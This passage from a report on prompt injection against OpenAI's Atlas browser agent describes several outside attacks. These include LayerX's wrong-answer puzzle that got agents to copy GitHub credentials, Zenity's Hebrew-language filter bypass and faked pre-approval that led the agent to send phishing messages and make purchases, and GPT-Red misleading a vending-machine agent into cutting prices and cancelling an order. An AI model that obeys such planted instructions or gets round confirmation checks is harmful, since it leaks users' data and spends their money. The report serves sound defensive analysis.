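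Much of the burden still fell on users, however. Safe Url may prompt the user to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar address, although Shadwell and Spânu had themselves warned that frequent prompts lead people to click without thinking. Personal users had to find Lockdown Mode in their settings and could switch it off for a single chat. Users who saw the "Elevated Risk" label had to decide for themselves whether they were comfortable with the danger it described.

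Agent mode changed little in this respect. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, a help page from 2026, still described a logged-out mode and a pause on sensitive sites. Users could also give the agent standing instructions, such as when to stop for approval. These instructions may help against ordinary mistakes, but they are more text for the model to follow, and an injection works by getting the model to follow other instructions instead.

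One product update encouraged the kind of task OpenAI had warned about. On 24 February, eleven days after announcing the labels, OpenAI said it had made the Atlas agent less "lazy" and gave the example of asking it to go through hundreds of emails and extract action items. That is safer than the open-ended email request Stuckey had warned against, but the agent still has to read hundreds of messages, any of which could come from an attacker, and the restructuring email was written to look like a list of action items.

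### Whether this departs from "defence in depth"

The 2026 measures mostly fill in what Stuckey had outlined. His October post listed "infrastructure security controls" alongside model training and monitoring, and logged-out mode already limited what a deceived agent could reach. OpenAI called the link check one layer of a "defense-in-depth strategy", and used the same term for Lockdown Mode in June. Its current overview of prompt injection still lists model training first among its protections, ahead of link checks and sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment), with user controls last.

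Some of the damage limits also predate the public argument for them. In early 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that data could leak through web addresses. The company added a first defence that December, he found ways around it, and by his account a stronger version arrived around August 2025, two months before Atlas launched. In a smaller example from the Atlas release notes, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's on 28 October 2025, six days after Pliny demonstrated the poisoned clipboard attack. The company did not mention Pliny, but the change should block that attack even if the model fails to notice it.

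The main change in 2026 was that OpenAI emphasised such limits more in public. These limits are relevant to Willison's worry that defence in depth would create a false sense of security. If every layer is a model judging whether text looks malicious, a well-written lie may pass them all. A separate clipboard or a blocked network request does not depend on that judgement, so it adds a different kind of protection.

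Shadwell and Spânu still saw value in training. They expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, a more ambitious hope than Stuckey's comparison with a trusted colleague. But they added that relying on such a model would not always be feasible or worth the cost, and advised developers to ask which controls should apply to a human in the same job, then build those.

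Stuckey has no known public statement on prompt injection from 2026, but that isn't evidence that he changed his mind. The 2026 posts are credited to Shadwell and Spânu or to the company alone. Fortune identified him as OpenAI's chief information security officer on 23 December 2025, and no later report is known that he left, was replaced or still holds the post.

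## Test results in 2026 and the closure of Atlas

In the summer of 2026, three teams of outside researchers publicized attacks on Atlas. In each of their tests, the Atlas agent could do considerable harm. Shadwell and Spânu had argued in March for limiting the damage a fooled agent can do. OpenAI's own test scores improved sharply over the same year.

### The puzzle that rewarded wrong answers

In June, the security vendor LayerX, which had found the ChatGPT memory flaw in Atlas's first week, published an attack it named BioShocking, after a video game whose hero lives in a false reality. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that accepted only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome to solve it. Once an agent had learned that wrong answers won, it seemed to stop following its usual rules. The game then directed it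 to copy login credentials from a private GitHub repository and hand them over, and all six products, including Atlas, did so.

Mascellino (2026) noted in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the credentials were in a harmless test file. LayerX, which sells browser security, did not say how many attempts it made, so its result shows that the trick could work on every product but not how often it did.

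OpenAI responded better than the other vendors. LayerX reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 October 2025, nine days after Atlas launched, and lists it as fixed. LayerX says that Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the three smaller companies never answered. LayerX does not give a date for OpenAI's fix or say whether a different game would still work.

In LayerX's test, the agents copied the credentials from GitHub without asking the user. LayerX argued that the theft would have been stopped if the agents had simply asked for confirmation before reading from a signed-in account. GitHub was also one of the two sites where Willison had failed to trigger Watch Mode.

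### What a fooled agent could reach

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), computer scientists at the University of Washington, assumed that some injections would work and asked what the browser would then let the attacker do. They concentrated on the same-origin policy, a rule in every modern browser that stops one website from reading or changing another. If a user has a bank's site and an attacker's site open together, the policy keeps the attacker out of the bank's page. But an agent that can read both may carry information from one to the other.

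In late January and early February 2026, researchers tested seven AI browsers by hand on websites they had built for the tests. They tried Atlas both with and without agent mode. In agent mode, Atlas could read content embedded in a page from another site, as could Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas's ordinary chat panel did not read it.

The researchers demonstrated data theft between sites only on Atlas in agent mode. That doesn't make Atlas the least safe of the seven browsers, because they tested only whether agents responded to basic instructions on a page. A better injection might have completed the theft in the other three browsers that could read embedded material.

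The main version of the attack works only if the sensitive site lets other pages embed it and still recognises the user there. Logged-out mode also helps, because the Atlas agent saw personalised pages only when it had access to the user's signed-in accounts. The study supports Stuckey's advice on this point.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, they "did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack". A company may reasonably ask for a complete attack before it treats something as a bug, but by March OpenAI's own engineers were telling developers to plan for injections that succeed, which is the situation the study examined.

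Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, according to the University of Washington. There is little sign that the gifts helped Microsoft, because the researchers reported that Edge's assistant was the only one that freely read tabs from different sites. Firefox was the least risky browser they tested, but it could also do the least for its user.

### Instructions in Hebrew

The most serious demonstration was Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, which the security company presented at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that the presentation covered successful attacks on five products, including Atlas.

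The researchers planted a comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to do an ordinary task related to the post, such as signing up for a newsletter, the comment led the agent to the researchers' website, which presented the harmful steps as part of signing up. In one attack, the agent sent phishing messages from the user's account to all of the user's contacts. In the other, it bought goods with the user's money and had them sent to the attacker. Signing up for a newsletter is a narrow request, like December's out-of-office reply, so Stuckey's advice to keep requests narrow would not have helped much.

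Zenity Labs nevertheless called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". A crude page that had fooled Comet failed on Atlas, which took it for a hacking site and refused to continue. The researchers eventually got past most of Atlas's defences because they relied on a model to judge whether something looked bad. One filter reacted strongly to instructions in English but barely to the same instructions in Hebrew. A check on sensitive sites stopped the agent at first but let it continue once the harmful action looked more like something the user wanted.

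The findings also suggest why OpenAI's confirmation step failed to stop the resignation email, which OpenAI did not explain in December. According to Zenity, the rule that Atlas must ask before sending a message was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads, so an injection could pose as the user and approve the message in advance. If the December agent worked the same way, it could send the resignation email without the user's approval.

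A deterministic safeguard in Atlas's code stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers failed to bypass it in a couple of days of trying. Instead, they had the agent ask the shop's own AI assistant to place the order, and the assistant did.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, less than three weeks after the December update. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" on 17 February. Zenity said there was no patch, and thought this understandable because the agent's purpose is to read content and act on it. Like LayerX, Zenity gave no success rate.

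None of these researchers reported a confirmed theft from a real Atlas user. They attacked test accounts and did not look for victims, so their results don't show how common such thefts were. A victim might also never learn why an agent had sent a message or opened a file. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique widely, and the three studies do not contradict that.

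### Scores on known attacks

In 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. These figures come from tests of the models themselves, without the filters and limits that OpenAI had built into Atlas.

The older tests measure how often the model resists instructions planted in the material that a tool returns to it. One uses known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. Another uses stronger attacks of a similar form through web search and functions (outside software that a model can call).

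| Model | Connector attacks resisted | Search and function-call attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3% in April, 100% in July | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.5 has two scores. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a lower score for it than for its predecessor, but in July the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a perfect score. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from recent versions of older models, so it may well have fixed the weakness between the two reports. That would be a small example of rapid response, although OpenAI did not say what it had changed.

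Sol was the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models. Terra, a cheaper model, scored higher than Sol on search and function calls, at 94.6 per cent, and Luna, the cheapest, scored slightly lower than Sol, at 89.7. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the updated versions in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, again gave Sol a perfect score on connectors but did not report a score for search and function calls.

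A perfect score on known attacks mostly shows that OpenAI has fixed old weaknesses. The 91 per cent score is more informative because it means that 9 per cent of attacks succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 61 per cent (1 − 0.91^10). Willison's objection to guardrails that nearly always work therefore applies to one of OpenAI's own figures.

Real attempts may not be independent. A model that resists one email will probably resist a close copy, so the chance that at least one of ten similar emails succeeds may be much lower than 61 per cent. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, which raises the chance. The 9 per cent rate also doesn't describe ordinary browsing, because every item in the test is a fairly strong attack, whereas most of the pages and emails an agent reads contain no injection.

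### GPT-Red

OpenAI described a more powerful automated attacker in *GPT-Red* on 15 July. The December attacker had practised on a browser agent, but GPT-Red trained against a varied group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time. OpenAI calls this self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

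The training also covered much more than browsing. In different scenarios, GPT-Red controlled part of a file, a banner on a web page, the text of an email or the output of a tool. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public.

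OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by rebuilding the test scenarios from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Both sides attacked GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the human attackers in 13 per cent. OpenAI did not say how much time or how many attempts each side had, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that human red-teaming alone would be enough.

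GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then used its attacks on the real agent. They made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI was still testing new safeguards when it published the result. Outside attackers could use the same approach on any agent they can simulate closely enough.

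OpenAI emphasised that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer. Stuckey was concerned about text planted by a stranger, which OpenAI calls an indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported much higher success rates for indirect injections, citing an update OpenAI made to the system card on 3 August. They succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Shadwell and Spânu had hoped that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but within this family, the most capable model, Sol, was fooled most often.

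OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time, about an eighteenth of Sol's rate. But OpenAI had trained Astra with the GPT-Red method and then measured it with GPT-Red's attacks, so the score may overstate the model's resistance. OpenAI also dropped the connector and search tests, saying they were no longer useful because recent models had become too good at them.

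### A test with other people's attacks

The same system card includes a test that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in 2026. The test covers coding, computer use and other tools. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol.

The 8.5 per cent is the success rate across 15 attempts, not the rate per attempt. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would be about 0.6 per cent. If the attacks always worked in 8.5 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, and 14 more would add nothing. Slowing down repeated attempts would help a great deal in the first case, but in the second OpenAI would need to find and fix the weak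 scenarios.

Astra improved on Sol roughly threefold on this test, compared with eighteenfold on GPT-Red's attacks. The two tests measure different things, but converting the 15-attempt figures to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, hardly narrows the gap. This is probably because training against GPT-Red only partly carries over to other people's attacks. The result is still progress on the question of generalisation, which OpenAI had left open in December.

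Gray Swan's test depends less on OpenAI's methods, but the two organisations work together. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on the earlier public competition, include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI models. Most of the attacks in the test predate Astra by several months, so someone who could study Astra and adapt to it might do better. No comparable figures are known for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded it in November.

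### The end of Atlas

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close Atlas, and shut it down on 9 August, less than ten months after launch. It moved agentic browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome. OpenAI presented the change as a merger of products, titling its closure notice *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI closed Atlas because of security. Zenity presented its attacks four days before Atlas closed, but OpenAI had known about them since January and had already announced the closure. OpenAI also offered an agent for Chrome, which would have been strange if it had decided that agents in web browsers were too dangerous.

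The protections that come from training apply wherever OpenAI uses the same models. Safe Url and Lockdown Mode are also parts of ChatGPT, so closing the browser did not in itself remove them. OpenAI also includes a confirmation policy in ChatGPT's system message, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. In July's tests of computer use, Sol scored 98 per cent on asking for confirmation before financial transactions and 99 per cent before high-stakes communications.

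The policy helps when nobody is attacking the agent. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where an agent could easily do something the user did not want. The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its rate of data leaks did not improve. Since the policy is text that a model reads, an attacker may be able to get round it as Zenity did in Atlas.

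Logged-out mode, Watch Mode, the separate clipboard and the block on the purchase button were part of Atlas's software. OpenAI had to rebuild them for the desktop app and the Chrome extension or do without them, and it is unclear which ones it rebuilt. The block on the purchase button matters most because it was the only barrier in Atlas that Zenity could not get past.
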